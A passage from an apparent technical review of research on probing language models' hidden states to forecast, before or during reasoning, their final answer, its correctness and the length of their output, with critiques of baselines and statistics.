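In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied a single question, in which a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10, even though half the runs used its reasoning mode.

Jo read the hidden states with an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states inserted into it. Just before the words that committed Qwen3-8B to a recommendation, the oracle's answer was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%). On unrelated prompts, it was "walk" in 4 of 23 readings (17%). Jo calls the results preliminary, and they are weak evidence of early commitment.

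The readings did not distinguish the runs that ended in walking from those that ended in driving. The oracle's answer was "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that ended in walking and in 5 of the 6 that ended in driving. Always predicting "walk" would have been right in 92% of all 210 runs, without using any hidden states. The unrelated prompts also had nothing to do with getting to a car wash, so they don't control for the effect of the question itself.

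The timing is uncertain too. These readings came just before the recommendation, which in some runs followed a long stretch of reasoning. At the start of the reply, the oracle answered "walk" in only 6 of the 16 walking runs, and the later rise to 10 was not statistically significant. The results also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the hidden states included the recommendation itself, the oracle identified it in 2 of 16 runs if Jo asked what answer the model was going to give, but in 11 of 16 if Jo asked whether the answer was going to be "walk or drive".

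The six driving runs still suggest that the model leans towards walking by default and that the reasoning occasionally overturns that, but six runs are far too few to establish this. Jo also describes stronger evidence from Cox and colleagues (2026), who trained probes on the last token before the reasoning and predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks.

### Parity and the limits of one forward pass

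The best evidence against early answers comes from tasks that need many small steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 12 tasks, from general knowledge to competition maths. One was parity, where the model says whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a string.

Take the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 and count the ones:

| Digits read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
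|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest digit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Parity so far | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even | odd | odd |

The eight-digit string has an odd number of 1s, and changing any one digit would make that number even. If every digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, someone who has seen seven of the digits still has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether the number is odd or even. In an exam question, by contrast, a few familiar words can make one option much more likely than the others.

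The pre-generation state comes from a single forward pass over the prompt, which can easily supply the digits, the length of the string and the fact that the answer will be "odd" or "even". To compute the answer itself, the layers would have to combine all eight digits. They could do this in three rounds, by working out the parity of pairs, then of pairs of pairs, and then of the whole string. A string of 1,024 digits would take ten rounds. A model with 64 layers may have room for this, but it does not necessarily learn to use its layers that way. Xu and colleagues cite theoretical work arguing that transformers need written steps for problems of this kind.

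Written reasoning makes the task much easier. After seven digits, the text contains the running count of 5. To continue, the model only has to look up that count and the next digit, which it can easily do in one pass. Because the text stores the intermediate result, the model can solve a long problem as a series of short ones.

Xu and colleagues tested whether hidden states predict the answer before the model writes these steps. Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes one token's hidden state through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer, which turns it into probabilities for the possible answers. They used it on Qwen3-32B and on a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on these tasks. The smaller model's reasoning was much shorter and more direct, so they treated its results as an upper limit on how much planning to expect.

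On parity, the probe scored 0.49 for the smaller model with three digits left to count, and 0.51 with either two or one left, where guessing gives 0.5. The score jumped to 0.97 once the model had counted the last digit. For Qwen3-32B, it jumped from 0.51 to 0.94 at the same point. So for a string like the one above, even with one digit left, the probe found no sign that the model had combined the running count with that digit.

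Xu and colleagues also had the models answer without any reasoning, and on parity the models' accuracy was close to chance. A stronger probe would probably not have found the answer before the reasoning began, because the models could not use it then.

Results were similar on a task called Cycle. The prompt lists arrows between points, which form either one large loop or two smaller ones, and the model has to say whether two of the points are on the same loop. The forecast stayed flat until the reasoning had traced a complete path or loop. Early forecasts were also near chance on a third task, which asks for the last digit of the largest sum obtainable from a list of numbers.

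The same probe did find early signals on CommonsenseQA and MMLU, where questions depend more on knowledge than on a sequence of steps. Xu and colleagues describe these signals as a rough "gist" of the answer, not the result of a plan. They also found that on almost every task, the early probe was less accurate than the model answering without reasoning, which argues against a hidden, fully worked-out solution. But Tele-Lens reads only one token at a time, and single-token probes nearly failed on R1 while attention probes did well. Some of the gap in accuracy may therefore come from the probe missing information that the model could use.

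### Answers that take shape in the text

School maths problems also need several steps, though fewer than a long parity string. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) used forced answering on 200 GSM8K problems, interrupting Qwen 2.5-3B's solution after each step to request the answer. The model was right 1.5% of the time before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the full solution.

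After the first step, the model could already answer 3.5% of the problems it eventually got right, and Qwen 2.5-7B could answer 4.1%. Each percentage represents only about four problems, and the confidence intervals extend to roughly 9% and 10%. The larger model also scored lower on its full solutions (49%) than the smaller one, so formatting issues may have hidden some correct answers. In a separate test that avoided these issues, Garcia supplied correct solutions one step at a time. Accuracy rose from 2% with no steps to 5% after one, 27% after two, 53% after three and 99% with the complete solution.

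These results are stronger evidence about what the models can output early than about what their hidden states contain. A state might contain enough information to rule out most numbers or favour a rough range, but not enough to produce the exact answer. Lucky guesses are also rare on GSM8K, where answers are free-form numbers, whereas a random guess on a four-option exam is right a quarter of the time. Garcia counted correct answers, while the probes on R1 predicted the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct.

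Mendi and Bent (2026) found a similar pattern in *Why2Speak*, where Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. The conversations were synthetic, and speaking was the right choice at about 13% of the decision points. A probe on the pre-generation state predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a text baseline. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the hidden state added little or nothing that the probe could detect. Without the baseline, 0.664 might have looked like modest evidence of an early decision.

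At the end of the reasoning, the AUROC was 0.976. This is weak evidence of when the decision formed, because the model may already have written its answer by then. Written answers also strongly influence models of this size. When Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B correct solutions that ended with a wrong answer line, its accuracy fell from 97% to 28%, and it repeated the wrong answer 63% of the time.

Mendi and Bent also sorted the model's stated reasons for speaking into five types, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. At the end of the reasoning, the type that a probe predicted from the hidden states matched the stated reason more closely than the correct one. Before the reasoning, the match with the stated reason largely disappeared. This suggests that the model formed its explanation as it wrote, though the late probe may only have detected the explanation already in the text. Information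 about which type of help the conversation needed was strongest before the reasoning and then faded. The hidden states therefore seem to represent what is missing from the conversation before they represent what the model will do about it.

### Does difficulty explain the conflict?

Boppana and colleagues propose that early answers occur on easy tasks, while hard tasks require real reasoning. The contrast between MMLU and GPQA supports this, but the two benchmarks differ in more than difficulty. The probes were also trained only on MMLU, and their average accuracy on GPQA was 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, so poor transfer could explain part of the slow start there. However, forced answering, which needs no training, showed the same contrast.

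Boppana and colleagues ran a better test by giving the same MMLU questions to smaller models trained to imitate R1. Averaged over all positions, probe accuracy rose from 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 88% for R1 itself. For the smallest model, forecasts started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The trend was not smooth, since the three middle sizes had similar curves and many of the probes on the two larger ones failed to train properly. Still, it suggests that how well a probe can predict the answer depends on how hard the question is for the particular model.

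Xu and colleagues instead kept the model the same and changed the task. They let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens. At the strictest threshold, the model skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions, 1.2% of GPQA questions and no parity problems. Average accuracy across the tasks fell by only 0.03 points. The order of the tasks fits the difficulty explanation, but the probe rarely met this threshold, even on the easier tasks.

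A more useful measure of difficulty than error rate alone is whether the model can produce its eventual answer in one pass, without writing any steps. R1 can usually do this on MMLU, but Qwen 2.5-3B can almost never do it on GSM8K, and Qwen3-32B does no better than chance on parity. Error rate can be misleading because Qwen3.5-4B solved nearly all of Han and colleagues' puzzles even though the answer was unreadable at the prompt, while Qwen3-8B may well have leaned early on towards the wrong answer it nearly always gave to the car-wash question.

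If this is the right measure, an early probe is mostly an indirect way to find out what the model would answer immediately. Some direct evidence supports this. When the probe and forced answering disagreed at the start of R1's reasoning on MMLU, forced answering was more often right about R1's final answer. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, however, the probe did better.

The speak-or-silent task shows that a model's immediate answer does not always predict its final one. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose to speak at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that fell to 23.2%, so reasoning usually reversed the immediate answer at these moments. An early answer predicts the final one only if reasoning tends not to change it, and how often reasoning changes it has to be measured separately for each task.

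Training can also change how early a decision is readable. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to choose immediately between speaking and staying silent. A probe at the prompt then predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a text baseline. This result is partly trivial because the choice was the next token. But the fine-tuned model also made better decisions overall than the original model did with reasoning. It missed 7.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 57.9% for the original, though it made slightly more unnecessary interruptions. The task itself therefore doesn't require written reasoning, although the original model needed it.

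## Predicting whether the answer will be correct

The probes in the previous section predicted something the model produces, such as an option or a tool call. Correctness also depends on something outside the model, such as an answer key or a set of tests that the model's code has to pass. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so a probe that detects hard questions will predict many of the failures, even if it detects nothing about how a particular run is going.

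Before the model starts writing, the best possible forecast is how often it gets that question right, which is the question's difficulty for that model. A probe on the pre-generation state is therefore only interesting if it estimates difficulty better than a predictor that reads only the prompt's text. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) makes a success rate its explicit target, training a probe on partial solutions to predict how often reruns will end in the right answer. Once the model has started writing, a probe might also distinguish runs that will end correctly from runs that won't.

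A poor choice of questions can create a second shortcut. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives the example of a benchmark that mixes easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ended. Nearly all the right answers come from the older questions, so a probe can predict correctness just by detecting dates. To address this, the study added obscure older facts that the model gets wrong and tested the probe on the older questions alone.

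### Forecasts from the prompt

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve three sets of maths problems step by step. They took one response per problem without random sampling and balanced the data so that half of the responses were correct, which means guessing would give 50% accuracy. Their probe, a small neural network, received the pre-generation state. For a text baseline, they trained the same kind of network on vectors from BERT, a 2018 language model often used to classify text.

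| Model | Problems | Probe | BERT baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA (algebra) | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese school exams | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA (algebra) | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Olympiad | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Chinese school exams | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The probe beat the baseline in all six cases, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. With 1,000 test problems per set, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain the smaller margins. Afzal and colleagues also compared Llama's 33 layers on the test problems. If they used that comparison to choose which layer to report, its score is partly due to luck.

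They argue that the hidden states contain information about intermediate calculations, which BERT cannot get from the text. A simpler explanation is that Llama represents maths problems much better than BERT does, so its hidden states give a better estimate of their difficulty. Two of their results favour this. On the Olympiad problems, Llama's accuracy figure was 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% with the whole response, although a probe that tracked the calculation should improve as the calculation proceeds. They also interrupted Llama halfway through 100 Olympiad solutions and asked for the answer, which matched the eventual answer only 28 times. So success was fairly predictable at a stage when the model mostly could not give its answer yet. (The interruption itself did some damage, since even at 99% of the way through only 57 answers matched.)

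The probe did not always keep its lead once the response had begun. On Mistral's AQuA responses, BERT was ahead at five of the ten points tested, which ranged from the start of the response to 90% of the way through. Mistral's failed solutions often contain remarks that the question or its options must be mistaken, and a text classifier can detect these remarks.

A probe scored higher on programming tasks. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40.1% of them. A linear probe on the model's hidden state before generation predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the first attempt would pass.

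Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so part of the probe's success could have come from length. To remove it, Di Cicco took each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state and fitted a straight line that predicts the number from n, the count of tokens in the prompt. The probe then received only what the line failed to predict:

h′_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j n)

h_j is the j-th number in the hidden state, and a_j and b_j define the line fitted to it. Di Cicco fitted the lines on the training tasks only, so no information leaked from the test tasks. The AUROC fell to 0.842. The method removes only linear effects of length, but more flexible predictors given the length alone reached an AUROC of at most 0.657, so length probably contained little more predictive information.

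More importantly, Di Cicco did not control for difficulty. LiveCodeBench sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard, but the paper does not compare the probe with a predictor that uses those labels or with any classifier that uses the prompt's wording. If a third of the tasks fell into each tier and the model passed 85%, 30% and 5% of them, it would pass 40% overall, as it actually did. The tier alone would then predict success with an AUROC of 0.87. The result shows that the model's hidden state at the prompt is a good predictor of which tasks it will fail, but the difficulty label might be nearly as good.

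### As an intermediate answer approaches

Reasoning models often reach an answer, question it and try again, so one run can contain several intermediate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these answers to see how a correctness signal changes during a run. They ran R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, on MATH problems and split each chain of thought where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each attempt and checked it against the correct answer.

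A probe using the hidden state at the end of an attempt predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.84. The text already contains the answer by then, so this result doesn't show that correctness can be predicted in advance. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained a probe on the ends of earlier paragraphs in the same attempt. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the attempt, 69% halfway through and 74% when the attempt was 95% complete, with a peak of 79%. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths of the attempt.

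The signal grows, but it is hard to tell how strong it is early on. About 77% of the intermediate answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been more accurate than the early probe. The probe's training gave extra weight to wrong answers, which can lower accuracy, so it may still have ranked answers better than chance. From the second attempt onwards, the prefix also contains earlier answers, and a model that has just solved a problem will often get the same result when it checks. The study has no text baseline to show how much of the forecast came from those earlier answers.

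A probe trained on MATH worked almost as well on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.83. On the much harder AIME competition problems, it still reached 0.76, but its probabilities were off by about 28 percentage points on average. Only about 35% of the model's intermediate answers on AIME were right, and a probe trained on a set of answers of which 77% are right will tend to overestimate the chance that an AIME answer is right. On MATH, the probabilities were accurate enough to be useful. Zhang and colleagues ended each run at the first answer to which the probe gave a probability above 85%, which used about 24% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%.

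### A looped model, 48 tokens in

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used much tighter controls and also compared different runs of the same question. The model was Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. An ordinary transformer passes each token's vector through its stack of layers once, but Ouro-RLTT loops through the same 48 layers four times, feeding the result of each pass into the next. Kirin's probe received the states from three layers on all four loops, averaged over the prompt and the output so far.

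Loops let us see when information becomes readable while the model computes a single token. In a separate test, Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers. At layer 8, the probe succeeded 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% for guessing. This kind of probe also worked on an ordinary transformer, so the signal does not depend on looping.

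The main test used Horizon Logic, a set of computer-generated puzzles. In one of them, the engine does not start and it is not raining. There are two rules: if the engine starts, it is raining, and if the valve is not closed, it is raining. The model has to say whether "the valve is closed" is true, false or unknown. (It is true, because an open valve would mean rain.)

Earlier versions of the paper used hidden states from just before the model's final answer line. Kirin later found that 56% of the usable responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been detecting whether a stated answer was correct instead of predicting whether a future one would be. The new test stops 48 tokens into the response and excludes any response in which a program detects a stated answer. Kirin chose the longest cut-off tried at which at least 75% of the training responses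 had not yet stated an answer, without looking at which answers were right.

This left 412 held-out responses to 165 questions. Only 45 responses ended in a wrong answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758. Surface features (the average and lowest log-probability of the 48 tokens) reached 0.515, so the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens barely predicted whether the answer would be correct. A classifier based on counts of words and short letter sequences in the same text reached 0.641. The probe's AUROC was 0.118 higher than this classifier's, with a 95% interval from 0.032 to 0.206.

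The lead disappeared against a stronger text baseline. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a more capable relative of BERT, on the prompt and the same 48 tokens, and this baseline reached 0.770. Another fine-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached only 0.552, which shows that a bigger language model is not automatically a better text baseline.

Puzzle difficulty was also a serious alternative explanation. The puzzles differ in proof depth (the number of rules needed to reach the conclusion), and depth and prompt length together predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.686. Because Kirin had made this check after seeing the main result, a second experiment used 1,164 new questions and an analysis fixed in advance. Its baseline combined the log-probabilities with six facts about the question, including its depth, number of rules and correct option. A forecaster working during generation would not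 have access to the correct option, but Kirin included it because the hidden states at 48 tokens already contain it, even in most runs that end in a wrong answer.

| Predictor | AUROC, first set (45 wrong) | AUROC, second set (59 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 | 0.530 |
| Facts about the question | 0.686 | 0.681 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 0.651 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 | 0.701 |
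| Hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 |

(On the first set, the facts are only depth and prompt length. On the second, they are all six facts plus the log-probabilities.)

On the second set, a few facts about the question therefore predicted success as well as 24,576 numbers from the hidden states did. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.734, an increase of 0.053 with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval includes zero depends on the arbitrary grouping of questions for cross-validation, and it excluded zero in 16 of 31 random groupings. The hidden states' additional contribution across questions is therefore small and uncertain. The probe may still detect more than difficulty, since two predictors can reach the same score using partly different information.

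### The score of 0.523

Ouro-RLTT often keeps writing after it has answered, and it sometimes gives a second, different answer. The first set's labels were based on the last answer in each response. When Kirin relabelled the responses by their first answer, the probe's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.758 to 0.777, but DeBERTa's fell from 0.770 to 0.523, which is close to guessing. (The log-probabilities happen to score 0.523 under the new labels too, but that is a coincidence.)

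DeBERTa's drop to 0.523 is more likely due to the instability of such a small test than to a signal that the hidden states contain and the text lacks. Relabelling reduced the number of wrong answers from 45 to 29, one fewer than the minimum Kirin had set in advance, and Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa with only one random seed. The second set is a better test because it used first-answer labels from the start and had 59 wrong answers. DeBERTa scored 0.701 on that set, slightly above the probe. The drop also makes the 0.770 less trustworthy, since DeBERTa's tie with the probe on the first set depends on which answer in a response counts.

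### Two answers to the same question

Kirin sampled four responses per question, so some questions had both right and wrong answers. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, a probe that detected only the question's difficulty would pick the right one about half the time.

On the second set, the probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for a baseline that used log-probabilities and question facts. The pairs come from only 43 questions, and the 95% interval runs from 64% to 83%. Kirin also scored all the responses, using only probes that had not trained on the question being scored. The right answer scored higher in 71% of 237 pairs on the second set and 68% of 209 pairs on the first. Early hidden states on these puzzles therefore contain information about how an individual run will end.

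However, that information is also in the text. The word-count classifier was right on 75% of the same 73 pairs, and DeBERTa on 72%. On the first set, the probe beat DeBERTa when Kirin scored all the responses, but DeBERTa was slightly ahead on the held-out pairs alone.

The probe seems partly to detect how soon a response will reach its answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong response reached its answer sooner than the right one. The probe was right on 76% of those pairs but on only 52% of the rest. All but a handful of the answers came after the 48 tokens that the probe received, so the probe is making a real forecast, but it seems mostly to forecast which run will answer first, on puzzles where quick answers tend to be wrong. Length can also be a strong clue in other settings. In all ten held-out runs in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026),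 a simple length rule detected one class of failed reasoning better than hidden-state probes did.

The haste explanation fits the GSM8K results, where right and wrong answers to the same problem arrived at similar times and the probe picked the right one in only 53% of 253 pairs. On a sister model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it did so in 57% of 102 logic pairs. Both intervals include 50%, but neither result rules out a signal. Ouro-RLTT gets about 95% of GSM8K problems right, which leaves few failures to study, and in a sample of the sister model's responses, most of the early text was invented answer options instead of reasoning.

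Kirin's first GSM8K labels also measured something besides correctness, because many of the answers marked wrong were just unfinished. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the marking program could read were correct. A probe could therefore have predicted many of the "wrong" labels by forecasting length. Afzal and colleagues' labels may have the same problem, because they capped responses at 512 tokens and Llama's responses to Olympiad problems averaged 402.

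### Predictors built from output uncertainty

A model's next-token probabilities also change over a run, and a predictor can use them without hidden states. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty at every token in five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their measures included entropy and p(1 − p), which is highest when the chosen token's probability, p, is 0.5. Another measure estimated how much p would vary if the model's parameters were slightly different. They summarised each measure by its slope, how closely it followed a straight line, and its average over the early, middle and late parts of the reasoning. A logistic regression then used these summaries to predict whether the answer would be correct.

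On GSM8K, the AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807, depending on the model. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, it ranged from 0.519 to 0.799, so for some models the method was barely better than chance. When the answer was wrong, uncertainty tended to be higher throughout the reasoning and, on most measures, to fall less towards the end.

With only the first 300 tokens, the best AUROC on GSM8K was 0.801, but 300 tokens may often cover the whole solution, including the answer. The Qwen3 models that Luo and colleagues tested averaged between 192 and 270 tokens on GSM8K with their reasoning mode off. Grünefeld and colleagues also generated only one response per question, so their predictor could be detecting hard questions. Scores were much lower in Kirin's GSM8K test, which allowed no stated answer. At 96 tokens, log-probabilities combined with facts about the problem reached 0.620, and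 hidden states reached 0.632. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the 0.801 comes from later in the solution or from the answer itself.

### What hidden states add to the text

The model computes its hidden states from the text, so they contain no information beyond what someone could work out from the text and the model. Their advantage is that the model has already done the processing, so a linear probe can use them with almost no extra computation, whereas using DeBERTa means fine-tuning and running a second model with hundreds of millions of parameters.

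How much the hidden states appear to add therefore depends on the baseline. Against BERT on maths problems, they added up to 7 points of accuracy. On Kirin's first set of puzzles, they beat the word-count classifier by 0.118. On the second set, once both predictors also received the facts about the question, the gain was 0.014, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.050. Against a fine-tuned DeBERTa, they gave no measurable gain on either set under the main labels. A good text baseline would be most informative on LiveCodeBench, which has the highest score of any of these tests and the weakest comparison.

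The advantage also shrinks if the user can wait for several finished responses. When a model answers the same question several times, answers that agree with one another are more likely to be right. Kirin built a baseline from this agreement, the length and confidence of the finished responses, and the facts about the question. Adding the early probe to this baseline made no measurable difference to decisions about which answers to accept, on either the logic puzzles or GSM8K. The probe is useful mainly because its forecast is available after 48 tokens, before any of the responses has finished.

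## Predicting how long the output will be

Of these forecasts, output length has the most immediate practical use, because servers can use it to schedule requests. A server handles many requests at once, and the time each will take is unpredictable without a forecast because the model generates text until it produces an end-of-text token. If requests run in order of arrival, a two-line answer can wait behind a long essay. Each request also uses more memory with every token. With length forecasts, a server can run short requests first and spread long ones across machines.

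Zheng and colleagues (2023) had the model estimate the length of its response before writing it. Such estimates tend to be poor, far less accurate than those from Dong and colleagues' probes, and generating them takes time. Later systems used either a small text model trained to predict length from the prompt or the hidden states that the main model computes anyway.

### Static and dynamic forecasts

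A static forecast uses only the prompt, while a dynamic forecast changes as the output grows. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OUTLETS*, write both as regressions. Let x be the prompt, h_0 the pre-generation state and L the number of tokens in the finished output. A static predictor estimates

L̂ = f(x, h_0)

After t output tokens, r_t = L − t tokens remain. A dynamic predictor estimates this number from the prompt, the output so far and the latest hidden state:

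r̂_t = f(x, y_1 … y_t, h_t)

The simplest dynamic forecast is a countdown, which starts from the static forecast and subtracts one for each token generated until it reaches zero. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, which is the average number of tokens the forecast is off by.

Suppose a model answers one prompt five times, and the answers are 120, 150, 180, 240 and 400 tokens long. A static predictor must predict the same length for all five. The prediction with the lowest average error is the median, 180, which is off by 60, 30, 0, 60 and 220 tokens, or 74 on average. The mean, 218, is off by 82 on average.

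A dynamic predictor can update its estimate as the model generates tokens. After 200 tokens, three of the five runs have ended, and the other two have 40 and 200 tokens left. The countdown from 180 has already reached zero, so it is wrong about both. A better predictor would use the fact that the run has passed 200 tokens, along with any sign that the answer is nearly finished.

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) measured this spread by sampling ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. An answer's length differed on average by 34.8 tokens from the median of the other nine and by 30.0 tokens from the median of all ten. The second figure is slightly too low because each answer helps set that median. The lowest average error a static predictor could reach lies between the two figures. A linear probe on the pre-generation state had an error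 of 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always predicting the median length, so even a perfect static predictor would improve on the probe by only about 8 to 12 tokens. The lowest possible error depends on the sampling settings and would be zero under greedy decoding.

### Linear probes on seven datasets

The GSM8K result comes from a larger study of Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. Merzouk and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict the output's total length from the pre-generation state and another to predict the remaining length from the state at any output token. Both probes used the states from all layers at once. Five of the study's seven datasets contain ordinary questions, and the other two ask the model to count up to a number n or down from it.

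The table gives the errors for Llama, in tokens. The constant baseline always predicts the median of the test set.

| Dataset | At the prompt: constant | At the prompt: probe | During output: constant | During output: countdown | During output: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 150.2 | 29.7 | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down | 150.2 | 5.3 | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 58.7 | 42.3 | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
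| MATH | 166.3 | 115.3 | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 204.2 | 117.2 | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts | 212.2 | 141.7 | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA | 57.9 | 44.2 | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

At the prompt, the probe predicted output length more accurately than a constant guess of the test set's median length in all 20 combinations of model and dataset that Merzouk and colleagues tested. On the five ordinary datasets, the probe's error was 57% to 88% of the constant's. This comparison is fairly strict, because a real forecaster would not know the test set's median.

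Some of the probe's advantage comes from information easy to get from the text. On GSM8K, a regression on prompt length and word counts had an error of 50.5 tokens, which is half the probe's improvement over the constant. Merzouk and colleagues did not try a stronger text baseline, such as a fine-tuned language model.

The counting results are less impressive than they look. The training and test sets both contain one prompt for every n from 0 to 300, so the probe was trained on every test prompt. When the model counts down, the first number it writes is n, so the pre-generation state must contain information about n for the model to produce the next token. This probably explains why the error is much smaller for counting down than for counting up, where the first number is always 0.

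Comparing the probe with the countdown shows whether hidden states during the output add anything to the forecast from the prompt. The probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of the 20 combinations, came within a token of it in 2 and did worse in the other 5. It may do worse because the countdown uses the exact number of tokens written so far, while the probe has to estimate this from one hidden state. A predictor that used both the token count and the hidden state would probably beat either method. Merzouk and colleagues report no text baseline for predictions made during the output, although the text of a half-finished solution often shows how much is left to do.

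Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the constant baseline on a different dataset in 29 of 44 tests, but probes trained on counting did so in only 2 of 28. A probe trained on counting can succeed by detecting n, which doesn't help it predict the length of an answer to a maths problem.

Merzouk and colleagues also dropped every response that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, which removed 16% of Llama's test responses on MATH and 31% on OpenThoughts. Long responses cause the most trouble for a server, and these results don't show whether a probe could have identified those responses in advance.

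### More elaborate predictors

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, predict length from the hidden states of all the prompt tokens, not just the last one. They average these states with the same formula as the attention probe used on DeepSeek-R1, but replace each token's learned score with the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. They chose entropy because, in a test with BERT, tokens with higher entropy tended to have more influence on the length forecast (a correlation of 0.45). A small network uses the average to assign probabilities to 20 ranges of length, and the forecast is the probability-weighted average of the ranges' midpoints. A progressive version adds the states of the tokens generated so far and predicts the remaining length at each step.

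On Xie and colleagues' own benchmark, the static version had an average error of 103 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 127 when the network received only the last prompt token's state. In their results, TRAIL, an earlier predictor that also uses hidden states, did better on reasoning prompts for both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, although they claim that the static version beats every other method in every scenario. The progressive version helped most with responses sampled during reinforcement learning, where the model answers each prompt several times. It reduced the error on those responses from 95 to 81 tokens.

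Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, borrow a method from reinforcement learning. They assign a small cost to every token still to come and discount later tokens by a factor γ, slightly below 1. The total is

G_t = −(1 − γ^(L − t))

With γ = 0.997, G_t is −0.26 when 100 tokens remain, −0.95 when 1,000 remain and −0.998 when 2,000 remain. It stays between −1 and 0 however long the output is, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, training on it gave lower errors than training on raw length. But converting the prediction back into tokens tends to underestimate the average length. If half the runs have 100 tokens left and half have 1,000, the average is 550, but averaging the two values of G_t and converting back gives about 309, so a server that used this figure to reserve memory would often reserve too little.

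Zhang and colleagues compared their length value model with entropy-guided pooling on the same 8,192 maths prompts, all answered by Qwen2.5-7B. At the prompt, the length value model's error was 194 tokens, against 228 for pooling. During the output, its error was 156 tokens, against 219 for the progressive version of pooling. The length value model is a separate language model trained to predict length from the text, without the generator's hidden states, so it is more like a strong text baseline than a probe. The result suggests that a small network on frozen hidden states misses a good deal of what a language model trained for the task can get from the same text.

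OUTLETS takes its hidden states from a part that some servers already have. In speculative decoding, a small draft network proposes the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. Wen and colleagues' draft network receives hidden states from three depths of the main model, and they added a second output that predicts length. They compared it with a small neural probe on the main model's hidden states, two fine-tuned text models and the main model's own estimates. These are the static errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens:

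| Test set | OUTLETS | Probe | BERT-type model | OPT | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 80.6 | 84.9 | 132.8 | 135.2 | 283.3 |
| Alpaca | 46.0 | 46.8 | 102.9 | 112.8 | 285.1 |
| LMSYS | 70.6 | 92.4 | 126.7 | 144.3 | 178.6 |

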